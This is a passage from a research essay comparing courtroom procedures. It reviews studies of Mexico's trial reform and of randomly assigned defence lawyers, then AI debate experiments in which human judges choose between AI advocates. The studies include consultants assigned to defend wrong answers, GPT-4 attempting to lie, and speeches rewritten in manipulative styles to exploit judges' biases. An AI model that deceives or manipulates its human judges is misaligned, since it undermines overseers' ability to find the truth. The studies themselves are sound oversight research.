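Here *N* is the number of people convicted at trial, and *e* is the share of them who are innocent. Ordinary appeals free a share *a* of those innocent people, and a share *d* of the rest are later exonerated. Suppose two countries each convict 100,000 people.

| | Country A | Country B |
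|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted at trial | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Freed on ordinary appeal | 50 | 800 |
| Innocent people with final convictions | 950 | 1,200 |
| Share of those later exonerated | 10% | 1% |
| Recorded exonerations | 95 | 12 |

Country B has about an eighth as many recorded exonerations as Country A, but it convicts twice as many innocent people at trial and leaves more of them with final convictions. If B's appeal courts had freed 1,200 people instead of 800, its trials would still be less accurate than A's, but only 800 innocent people would have final convictions, fewer than in A. Anyone comparing procedures therefore has to specify whether they are comparing first trials or whole systems.

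### Mexico's change of procedure

Studying one country before and after a reform avoids many of these problems. Mexico is the best-studied case. Under its old system, judges ruled almost entirely on a written file that prosecutors had assembled. Only 42% of prisoners from this period said a judge was present at their trial. Courts had long accepted confessions despite signs that suspects had been beaten. In 2008 Mexico voted to replace this system with oral, adversarial trials. The reform also excluded confessions made without a defence lawyer present and had a separate judge check whether each arrest was lawful.

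Districts switched at different times, which lets researchers separate the reform's effect from national trends. For example, if the share of arrested people who report torture falls from 50% to 40% in districts that have switched, and from 50% to 45% over the same period in districts that haven't, the reform's estimated effect is a reduction of 5 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the reform the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of districts.

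In *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020) studied Mexico's change from inquisitorial to adversarial procedure using a 2016 survey of 58,127 prisoners. Among those arrested before the reform, 56% reported torture such as suffocation or electric shocks, compared with 38% of those arrested after it. Most of that drop reflects other changes over the period. By comparing districts, they estimate that the reform reduced torture by 4 to 6 percentage points and beatings by 6 to 8.

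Magaloni and Rodriguez tested the assumption about similar paths by pretending that the reform had happened two, three or four years early, and found no effect at those false dates. The sample contained fewer people arrested for theft after the reform, so they also checked whether changes in the sample explained the fall in torture. These changes accounted for less than one point of it.

The survey reached only people in prison, which may make the fall in torture look larger than it was. Judges under the new system had to release anyone whom the police had detained unlawfully, so the survey may have missed some torture victims who went free.

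The study doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody established which prisoners were guilty. Less torture should lead fewer innocent people to confess. But torture also produces some true confessions, so the reform could have reduced false convictions while increasing false acquittals.

### Planted evidence

In *Fabricated justice*, Magaloni and Salmón (2026) used a second survey, from 2021, to study what police and prosecutors did once they could rely less on forced confessions. They estimate that the reform reduced torture by 8.5 percentage points, from 58%. They also estimate a 3-point rise, from 17%, in the share of convicted prisoners who said the evidence against them included drugs or weapons, and a 2-point rise, from 22%, in drug-trafficking convictions. (One passage in the paper calls this last change a fall, but the estimate is positive.) Homicide convictions didn't clearly change.

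Magaloni and Salmón argue that police were planting the drugs and weapons. Salmón spent 18 months observing prosecutors in Mexico City. At one office, the same woman posed as the victim in several robbery cases, under a different name each time. In another case, police brought in a bag of marijuana that still had "police" and a price written on it. One prosecutor said that most of the people police framed were guilty, apparently meaning guilty of other crimes, but convicting them of a robbery that never happened would still be an error.

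These observations show that the new system produced some false convictions, but not that it produced more than the old one. Salmón arrived after the reform, so he couldn't observe how often police had planted evidence before it. The comparison between districts excludes Mexico City, because the city introduced the reform one type of crime at a time. The survey doesn't show whether police planted the drugs or found them, and police who could no longer rely on confessions had reason to look for genuine physical evidence. However, officers interviewed in Mexico's three largest cities described planting evidence as a way to meet the new requirements.

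The estimate for torture is also less certain than the paper suggests. When Magaloni and Salmón tested a false reform date 24 months before the real one, torture appeared to fall by 4 points, which is more than two standard errors. Some of the 8.5-point fall may therefore be part of a decline that had already begun, although a second statistical method also indicated that the reform reduced torture.

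Even a perfect estimate of the reform's effects wouldn't isolate the effect of adversarial procedure, because Mexico also excluded unsupervised confessions, put judges in the courtroom and strengthened the right to a defence lawyer. An inquisitorial country could make all three changes and still have the judge lead the questioning. Mexico's old system was also a poor example of inquisitorial procedure, because the judge wasn't in the courtroom to question anyone.

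A study of verdicts would miss the effects of reform that occur outside court. Magaloni and Rodriguez cite research by Kronick and Hausman finding that similar reforms reduced arrests in Colombia and Venezuela and increased extrajudicial killings in Venezuela.

### A comparison that could settle it

To find out which procedure is more accurate in real courts, researchers would need a staggered reform like Mexico's and DNA tests like Virginia's. They would need to test stored evidence from random samples of both convictions and acquittals, from before and after the change, in districts that switched early and late. The reform would have to change who gathers and presents the evidence without changing the rules on confessions and access to lawyers.

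If 12% of convictions were wrong under one procedure and 8% under the other, such a study would need about 880 usable DNA results from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Virginia project had 231 in total. Comparing changes across districts would take even more results. DNA would also settle only cases where the dispute is about who committed the crime, so the result might not apply to a case like the cyclist's, where everyone agrees who was driving.

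## How far a more skilled lawyer changes the result

Even within one court system, two defendants facing the same evidence may get different results because they have different lawyers. If fact-finders followed the stronger case, this would happen only when a lawyer failed to present that case properly.

Lawyers' records can't show how much skill matters, because lawyers and clients usually choose each other. A lawyer who wins half her cases may be better than one who wins a quarter, or she may turn away clients with hopeless cases. If a court assigns clients at random, each lawyer gets the same mix of guilty and innocent clients, and of strong and weak evidence, apart from luck. Over enough cases the luck evens out, and any remaining gap in results must come from the lawyers.

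### A lottery for murder defendants

In April 1993, Philadelphia began sending every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders. The other four got private lawyers, whom judges appointed and the county paid. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005. (Anderson had previously worked in another unit of the defenders' organisation.)

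Many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment, often because of a conflict of interest. Only 59.2% of those assigned a public defender still had one at their formal arraignment, while 15.5% of the others had switched to one. People who switch may have unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by their original assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the switching. For example, the two groups' rates of life sentences differed by 6.7 percentage points. The assignment raised the share of defendants with a public defender by only 43.7 points, so the effect of having one was 6.7 / 0.437, or about 15 points. The last column of the table also adjusts for the defendants' backgrounds and charges.

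| Outcome | Assigned an appointed lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

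The effects on life sentences and prison time are well supported, but the effect on murder convictions is less certain. It is only 5 points before the adjustments, with a standard error of nearly 6. The adjusted effect is barely statistically significant, and is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

Much of the difference arose before any judge or jury heard the evidence. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. Appointed lawyers' clients went to trial more often but were no more likely to avoid conviction altogether.

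The appointed lawyers also had little reason to prepare. They received a flat $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it didn't, plus up to $400 for each day in court. If two of them had worked as many hours as lawyers in federal death penalty trials, they would have earned about $2 an hour. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs and could hire experts without asking a judge. Some of the people Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought the appointed lawyers were at least as good as the public defenders in the courtroom. If so, the public defenders' advantage came mostly from preparation and advice to clients.

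### Good and bad draws

*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compared 76 public defenders in the same Las Vegas office, using 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005. The office assigned each lawyer hearing dates months in advance, before anyone knew which defendants would appear on them.

Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th. Some of that gap is probably luck, since Abrams and Yoon's test statistic implies that chance accounts for about 40% of the variance between lawyers. If the 14 points come from the lawyers' raw averages, the gap due to ability is closer to 11 points.

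The effect on sentences is less clear, because the paper puts the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles at 5.8 months in its results section but 1.2 months in its introduction. The average sentence is about 7 months. The smaller figure may be a mistake, since 1.2 months is also the estimated benefit of ten more years' experience. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), found that adding the lawyer's identity to a statistical model doubled how much of the variation in sentence length it could explain.

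Public defenders in Las Vegas keep a case from start to finish. *Assembly-Line Public Defense* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) describes offices that instead pass defendants from one lawyer to the next. One lawyer's ability may matter less in those offices.

A newer study from Texas, *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026), found a smaller gap. It used 20,895 misdemeanour charges in the county that contains Austin, where a rotating list assigned defendants to 180 private lawyers. Courts dismissed 53% of the charges. After a correction that removes much of the luck from the estimates, moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points.

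In Las Vegas, more experienced lawyers got better results, but in Texas the better lawyers had slightly less experience on average and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in lawyers' quality, so credentials would have been a poor guide for a client choosing a lawyer.

Comparing people charged together also holds the evidence roughly constant. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* does this in San Francisco, where the assignment of public defenders in such cases was plausibly as good as random. Having a public defender instead of an appointed lawyer reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and shortened prison terms by 10%.

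These studies provide less evidence about how lawyers influence fact-finders, because so few cases reach trial. In Las Vegas, far fewer than 5% of felonies did. A lawyer's reputation with juries may affect the deal a prosecutor offers, but so may the lawyer's patience or knowledge of which prosecutor to call. There is a little evidence about acquittals from Philadelphia. In 89 two-defendant cases where one defendant had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients. Defendants are counted here by the lawyer who actually represented them, so switches between lawyers may have affected the figures.

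### Do judges know a good lawyer when they see one?

Harry Blackmun, a U.S. Supreme Court justice from 1970 to 1994, graded the lawyers who argued before him. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) compared his grades with the justices' votes. Its main finding, as quoted in Washington Monthly, was that the chance of a justice voting for a side "increases dramatically" if its lawyer argues better than the opponent. The grades partly reflected conventional signs of a lawyer's credibility and weren't simply a product of Blackmun's ideology. A follow-up by the same researchers used a random sample of 539 cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *The Influence of Oral Arguments*.

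The link between grades and votes doesn't prove that good arguments win votes, because lawyers with the better legal position may simply sound better. The Monkey Cage's *More on the Persuasiveness of Oral Arguments* (2012) discusses this objection. Johnson and colleagues had replied that the Court takes difficult cases, in which neither side clearly has the better position. That helps only a little, because a case that divides the Court can still look one-sided to each justice, and justices who find the same legal position convincing may also admire the same argument. Nobody assigns Supreme Court lawyers to cases at random, so the grades, unlike the Las Vegas hearing dates, can't separate the effect of the advocate from that of the case.

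In 2008, Posner and Yoon surveyed judges about the quality of the lawyers they saw for *What Judges Think of the Quality of Legal Representation*. The 666 who responded included trial and appeal judges from federal and state courts, according to Litigation & Trial's *Judges on the Quality of Legal Representation* (2010). The judges reported significant gaps in quality between the two sides in 20% to 40% of criminal cases, according to Federal Tax Crimes' *Posner and Yoon on What Judges Think* (2011). Federal judges generally rated public defenders about as highly as prosecutors, and court-appointed lawyers significantly lower.

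That ranking agrees with results from random assignment. Anderson and Heaton cite a study by Radha Iyengar, who found that expected sentences were 16% shorter for clients of federal public defenders than for clients of appointed lawyers. So judges seem to recognise real differences between lawyers. But federal judges also pass the sentences, so their opinion of a lawyer could partly explain the gap.

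The survey responses also suggest that juries react differently from judges to unequal lawyers, and that the effect on juries may be larger in civil cases than in criminal ones, but judges' beliefs about jurors are weaker evidence than jurors' actual behaviour. Asking jurors to rate the lawyers would have the same problem as Blackmun's grades, since a juror who has decided to acquit may remember the defence lawyer as the better one. Anderson and Heaton also cite a 2010 study by Jennifer Bennett Shinall, who found that the prosecutor's skill affected outcomes more than the defence lawyer's.

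### Better evidence or undeserved wins

A more skilled lawyer can make a verdict more accurate or less. In the cyclist case, a good defence lawyer might find camera footage, which a weaker lawyer would have missed, showing that the light was green (informative skill). The same lawyer might instead make the truthful woman at the bus stop look confused, and win a case that her client should lose (distorting skill). Both kinds of skill reduce convictions, so they look the same in court records.

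Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. With weak defence lawyers, courts convict 64 of the guilty and 6 of the innocent, so 78% of verdicts are correct. Better lawyers then win five more acquittals. Accuracy rises to 83% if all five of those clients are innocent and falls to 73% if all five are guilty. Court records would show 65 convictions in both cases, so conviction counts can't be used to tell whether better lawyers made verdicts more accurate.

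The Philadelphia figures put a rough limit on how much of the effect came from clearing innocent people. With appointed lawyers, about 56 of every 100 defendants were convicted of murder. If 4% of those 56 were innocent, roughly the rate Gross and colleagues estimated for death sentences, that is about 2 people. Public defenders prevented about 11 murder convictions per 100 clients, if the adjusted estimate is right, so clearing every innocent client would explain only about 2 of the 11. Even if 10% were innocent, clearing them all would explain about 6.

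Most of the others had probably committed some crime, which would explain why public defenders' clients were about as likely to be convicted of something. But they may not have been guilty of murder. If a killing was manslaughter, a lawyer who gets the charge reduced makes the result more accurate. Whether it was manslaughter can depend on what the defendant intended, which is harder to check than who fired the gun.

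The public defenders had more investigators, more expert help and more time with clients, which suggests that their skill was informative. However, the partisan students in the 1973 experiment passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, so a better-prepared lawyer can also give the court a more one-sided selection of true facts. This does little harm when the defence is catching up with a well-prepared prosecution, but more when the better-prepared side was already ahead.

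In the Texas data, the top tenth of lawyers also helped Black defendants more than White ones, mainly on charges that are harder to prove, such as those that depend on intent. On these charges, a top lawyer raised the chance of dismissal by 15 percentage points more for Black defendants than for White ones. There was no reliable difference on charges that are easier to prove, such as driving without a valid licence. The extra dismissals came before trial, and there was no sign that the top lawyers won them by filing more motions. Perhaps they showed prosecutors real weaknesses in the evidence. They may also have talked prosecutors out of valid charges, since the evidence against a guilty defendant can be weak.

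None of the random-assignment studies described here recorded who was actually guilty, so they can't show whether better lawyers made the results more accurate. To separate the two kinds of skill, researchers need to assign lawyers at random and also know the truth about each case. They could retest stored DNA, as in Virginia, from a city that had assigned lawyers at random, but they would need a lot of cases. If 5% of the 480 Philadelphia defendants assigned to public defenders were innocent, that would be only 24 people, and many of their cases would have no usable DNA. It would be more practical to use Damaska's filmed crime, assign strong and weak lawyers to each side at random, and see whether the strong ones improved accuracy as much as they helped their clients.

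### Unequal lawyers and unequal judges

Posner and Yoon report that when judges explained the gaps in quality they saw, they often cited the parties' resources. Such gaps are a problem for accuracy as well as fairness, as in the example of the driver who could afford only one engineer.

Defenders of adversarial procedure can reply that investigating judges vary too, and that a defendant who is assigned a careless judge can't hire a better one. Anderson and Heaton cite research showing large differences between American immigration judges, and between other judges in the sentences they pass. None of these are investigating judges, but investigating judges probably differ in thoroughness too.

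How much this reply helps depends on who gets the better investigators. Suppose half of all investigating judges find the decisive evidence 80% of the time and the other half 40%. If courts assign judges without regard to wealth, rich and poor defendants both have a 60% chance that the judge will find it. In an adversarial court, suppose rich defendants' lawyers find it 80% of the time and poor defendants' lawyers 40%. If 95% of defendants are poor, about the share of Philadelphia's murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer, lawyers would find the evidence in only 42% of cases.

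Public money can narrow this gap, as Philadelphia's defenders show. Anderson and Heaton also suggest making prosecutors disclose more before trial. When they wrote, American defence lawyers often saw most of the prosecution's witnesses for the first time in court, which rewarded lawyers who could cross-examine well without preparation. More disclosure would make the result depend less on that talent and give the honest side more of the clues that helped adversarial procedure in the experiment by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek.

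## Human judges choosing between two AI advocates

The studies of randomly assigned lawyers had no record of who was guilty. In debates between AI advocates, researchers know which side is right, so they can check whether the judge chose correctly.

These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate, the consultant, and can ask it questions. The experimenter has the consultant defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than guessing.

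Consultancy is a poor model of an inquisitorial court, because the consultant argues for a side, as a party's lawyer would, and the judge can't collect evidence herself. If judges do better after debates than after consultancy, that shows two partisans are better than one, but a neutral investigator might be better than both. The AI debates described here also use the same model on both sides, so they don't test what happens when a skilled advocate with a weak case faces an unskilled advocate with a strong one.

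### A story the judge can't read

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges one or two rounds of human-written argument about hard reading-comprehension questions. The judges' accuracy didn't improve, according to Carro and colleagues.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a positive result by letting the debates run longer and giving the advocates source material that the judge couldn't see. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. Nineteen people, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as advocates and judges, and GPT-4 replaced the human advocates in some sessions.

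*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of it picked the most persuasive.

| Advocates | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% |
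| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% |

In the 2024 experiment, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The evidence for debate's advantage is strong when judges read finished transcripts (*p* = 0.001) and weaker when they could ask questions during the exchange (*p* = 0.048). Asking questions didn't make debate judges more accurate, perhaps because the opponent was already challenging each claim.

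The 2023 result for human advocates is less certain. The difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and the consultancies began in June, four months after the debates, with a partly different set of people.

In 2023, judges were no more accurate with two GPT-4 debaters than with a single GPT-4 consultant, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. A single advocate becomes more likely to mislead judges as it gets better at arguing, which is the main reason to expect that adding an opponent will help more with stronger models.

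Both teams reviewed the judges' mistakes. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge never got the decisive passage out of a consultant who was hiding it, which contributed to 52% of the mistakes in 2023 and 74% in 2024. In debate, the most common problem was that the honest advocate failed to use the best evidence (46% and 67%). So even when the story contained the answer and one side wanted to reveal it, the judge depended on that side to find the right passage, much as a client depends on a lawyer.

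### How much the quotations did

A judge who can't read the story can't tell a true summary from an invented one, so quotations she knows to be genuine help her a lot. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges. The judges were less accurate when the advocates could argue but not quote, and most accurate when the advocates could only quote, so the advocates' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one.

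Nobody ran the same test on the human judges, so we don't know how much of their 28-point gain over unaided guessing came from quotations. The best evidence is a questionnaire answered by 16 of them, 81% of whom said they relied mostly on quotations.

Quotations can't explain all of debate's advantage over consultancy, because consultants could quote too. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in a debate, and their judges still did worse. An opponent adds a different selection of quotations. If the consultant quotes a captain promising to return and leaves out the page where he admits he was lying, a judge can ask vague questions for a long time without reaching that page, whereas an opponent who has read the story can quote it.

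The judges in both experiments were also unusually good. Many of the judges in 2023 were experienced debaters. In 2024 the researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. Ordinary jurors might do worse with the same transcripts.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

People judging questions about an unfamiliar story have no reason to favour either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had already made up their minds. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied.

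Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The final difference between debate and consultancy, about 10 points, is statistically significant.

Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream judges, who ended 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For the sceptics, the gap was only 5 points and could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups isn't significant either (*p* = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

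The experiment is also a weaker test of prior belief than it sounds. Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were right about 62% of the claims and the mainstream judges about 64%, so their general opinions evidently had little to do with whether they could answer the specific questions.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues connected general and specific beliefs much more closely. Their October 2026 paper reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The experiments used no hidden text or checked quotations, and most judges read only one debate.

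One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it paid for research but gave up because such flights weren't viable. The advocate for the false answer also had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, and argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Its opponent brought up Concorde. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle the matter at once, but any other judge has to rely on what the two advocates say.

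Before the debate, each judge chose which of two general statements they believed, for example that people had built supersonic aircraft or that they hadn't. The researchers kept the numbers of judges who started with the right belief and the wrong one roughly balanced, sometimes by dropping people at random.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
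| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise in judges' accuracy after debate is significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). Accuracy started below chance because nearly half the judges held a false belief that pointed them to the wrong answer. The debates clearly moved judges towards the truth, but left them not much more accurate than chance, with 53 right answers out of 92 (58%, 95% confidence interval about 47% to 67%).

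The comparison with consultancy is harder to interpret. The debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve, and among judges with a false general belief the starting gap was 17.5 points. The human results for each protocol were compared with its own starting level, with no reported direct test of debate against consultancy, but the published counts allow a rough one. Fisher's exact test on the final answers alone (53 of 92 against 39 of 80) gives a *p* of about 0.3. Comparing how much each group changed gives about 0.03, before any correction for running several tests. Whether debate beat consultancy here depends on which comparison one trusts, and the unequal starting points are a problem for both.

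A further 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same subject. They answered 58.4% of the second questions correctly, compared with 50.6% of the original ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. That may be true, but 58.4% isn't significantly above chance, and the second set of questions could have been slightly easier.

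### Keeping right answers

Splitting the judges by whether their first answer was right reduces the problem of unequal starting points. The table does this for the science questions and for the mainstream judges of the COVID-19 claims, using percentages calculated from the published figures.

| | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: right at first and still right | 87% | 64% |
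| COVID-19: wrong at first and then right | 43% | 42% |
| Science: right at first and still right | 89% | 56% |
| Science: wrong at first and then right | 35% | 41% |

In both experiments, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Its advantage was that fewer judges gave up a right answer. This makes sense, because a judge who starts out right and gets a dishonest consultant hears only an attack on her answer, whereas in a debate someone always defends it. A judge who starts out wrong also hears her answer defended, so debate makes judges less likely to change their minds in general. On the science questions, 25% of judges switched after a debate and 43% after a consultancy.

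A debate can still lower accuracy if the judges are accurate enough to begin with. At the rates in the table, judges lose more right answers than they gain if more than about 77% of their first answers are right. That threshold is about the same in both experiments, though people who know a subject well would probably be harder to talk out of a right answer than these judges were.

### When the single adviser is usually right

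Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that someone deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But the models people use don't deliberately give wrong answers half the time, which is an important difference.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%), compared with 70% after a debate. A consultant who was right about 70% of the time would be enough to match debate. But a judge who always accepted the 90% consultant's answer would be right 90% of the time.

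Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something close to a choice between two AI advocates. They told 192 people that an AI system was usually but not always correct. Each person answered four questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of the invented language Lojban, and could chat with the AI about each. The AI's own answer was right for exactly three of the four. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

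People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, compared with 75% for the AI alone. The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall. They made people more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. The arguments also made people less likely to follow the AI in general, which meant rejecting some correct answers, since the AI was right three times out of four.

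This was barely a debate, since neither argument answered the other, but it does show why a 50% consultant is such a weak alternative to debate. Michael and colleagues chose that consultant as a worst case, because a model trained to please people may learn to sound right when it is wrong. If an AI is honest on easy questions but deceptive on a few important ones, its average record offers little reassurance. For an ordinary adviser that makes honest mistakes, though, the experiments with 50% consultants overstate how much a debate would help.

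### Confidence

A judge's confidence could be useful even when her accuracy is modest, if it shows which decisions need a second look, as it did in the 2024 story debates. After judgements made with less than 75% confidence were set aside, 65% of the questions remained, and judges answered about 94% of those correctly.

The same approach worked less well on the science questions. Among people who had read a debate, those at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Only 28% of judgements passed that threshold. Consultancy was worse, because it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68.

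Rahman and colleagues scored judges' confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people are and whether they are right. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges averaged 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

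The 2023 experiment ranked its judges by a similar measure. A judge who gave probability *p* to the correct answer, after choosing *t* times to continue, scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with people, even though judges in those consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time. They lost some points for long sessions and some for being very sure of a wrong answer. In all four kinds of session, judges who were more than 90% sure were overconfident.

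### Voting and talking it over

In the 2024 story debates, combining several judges' votes and weighting each by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

Carro and colleagues afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both rises are statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), and 65.3% is the best result for human judges in the paper.

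The final majority figure is about what the theory of juries predicts. The researchers drew the groups from the debate and discussion experiments, where 58.6% of individuals were right after reading a debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 62.8% of the time. Voting also makes the debate's effect look larger, because it lowers accuracy when most people are wrong and raises it when most are right. The extra benefit from weighting votes by confidence is two groups out of 72, too few to show that it's the better rule.

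Discussion did not detectably improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it by text in groups of two to four. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, though that gain wasn't significant after correction. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, but average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. In another condition, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that took opposite sides. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

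The members of a group had all read the same arguments, so they may have had little new to tell one another. Real jurors have usually sat through days of testimony, and one may have noticed something the others missed. Jurors also talk for much longer than these groups did, which was between three and ten minutes. These discussions are therefore weak evidence about what happens in a jury room.

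## Machine-written arguments and manipulative style

In the AI debates described so far, both advocates argued in much the same way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only one advocate uses a style meant to exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

### The same evidence in a different style

The debates were based on four short detective stories about crimes such as the theft of a diamond necklace. One AI advocate accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each side spoke three times, first to set out some facts, then to make its accusation, and finally to rebut the other side. Neither could invent evidence, and the judges saw only the debate.

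Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which a model had rewritten one side's last two speeches in one of four styles. The styles were anchoring (building the later speeches around facts from the opening), faulty reasoning, jargon and extra length. Each style appeared on the honest side in some versions and on the dishonest side in others. The 369 judges, recruited online, each read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they picked the side that accused the culprit.

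| Version of the debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side altered | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker altered | 149 | 49.7% |

To combine these results, Liu and colleagues gave each debate a score *X* of 1 if the first speaker had the altered style, −1 if the second speaker had it, and 0 if neither did. They then estimated how the probability *p* of choosing the first speaker depends on that score:

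$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.448 + 0.366X$$

This gives 69.3% when *X* is 1 and 52.0% when it is −1. The gap combines a shift towards the first speaker and a shift towards the second, so the average shift towards the altered side is half the gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002).

The equation assumes that a style helps both speakers about equally, so the figure for the plain debates should be 61%. It was actually 70.8%, higher than when the first speaker had the altered style. With only 72 judges, the difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the styles helped only the second speaker.

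The estimated shift was 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for faulty reasoning. None of these is statistically significant on its own, since only about 75 people judged each style. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so length may not explain all of their effect.

Even without manipulation, the judges did little better than guessing. They were right in 51% of the plain debates, compared with 78% to 88% in the story debates of 2023 and 2024, where the software marked genuine quotations. Average accuracy was about the same in the altered debates because the styles helped the honest side as often as the dishonest one. If the two groups were about equal in size, as planned, the published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the honest side used the altered style and 43% when the dishonest side did.

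Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. In the plain debates, judges were right 75% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier. The estimate for style doesn't have this problem, because each story had every style on both sides.

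The 8.6-point shift probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change of style. Before the experiment, six AI models judged every debate, and Liu and colleagues kept an altered version only if it moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it. They regenerated the rest. But an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked, so the selection makes the test more like the situation they are worried about.

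The opponent was also at a disadvantage because its speeches stayed the same as in the plain debate, so it could never point out that the other side's reasoning was faulty or that its jargon added nothing. The main argument for debate is that an opponent will expose such tricks, so the experiment shows how judges cope when nobody exposes them.

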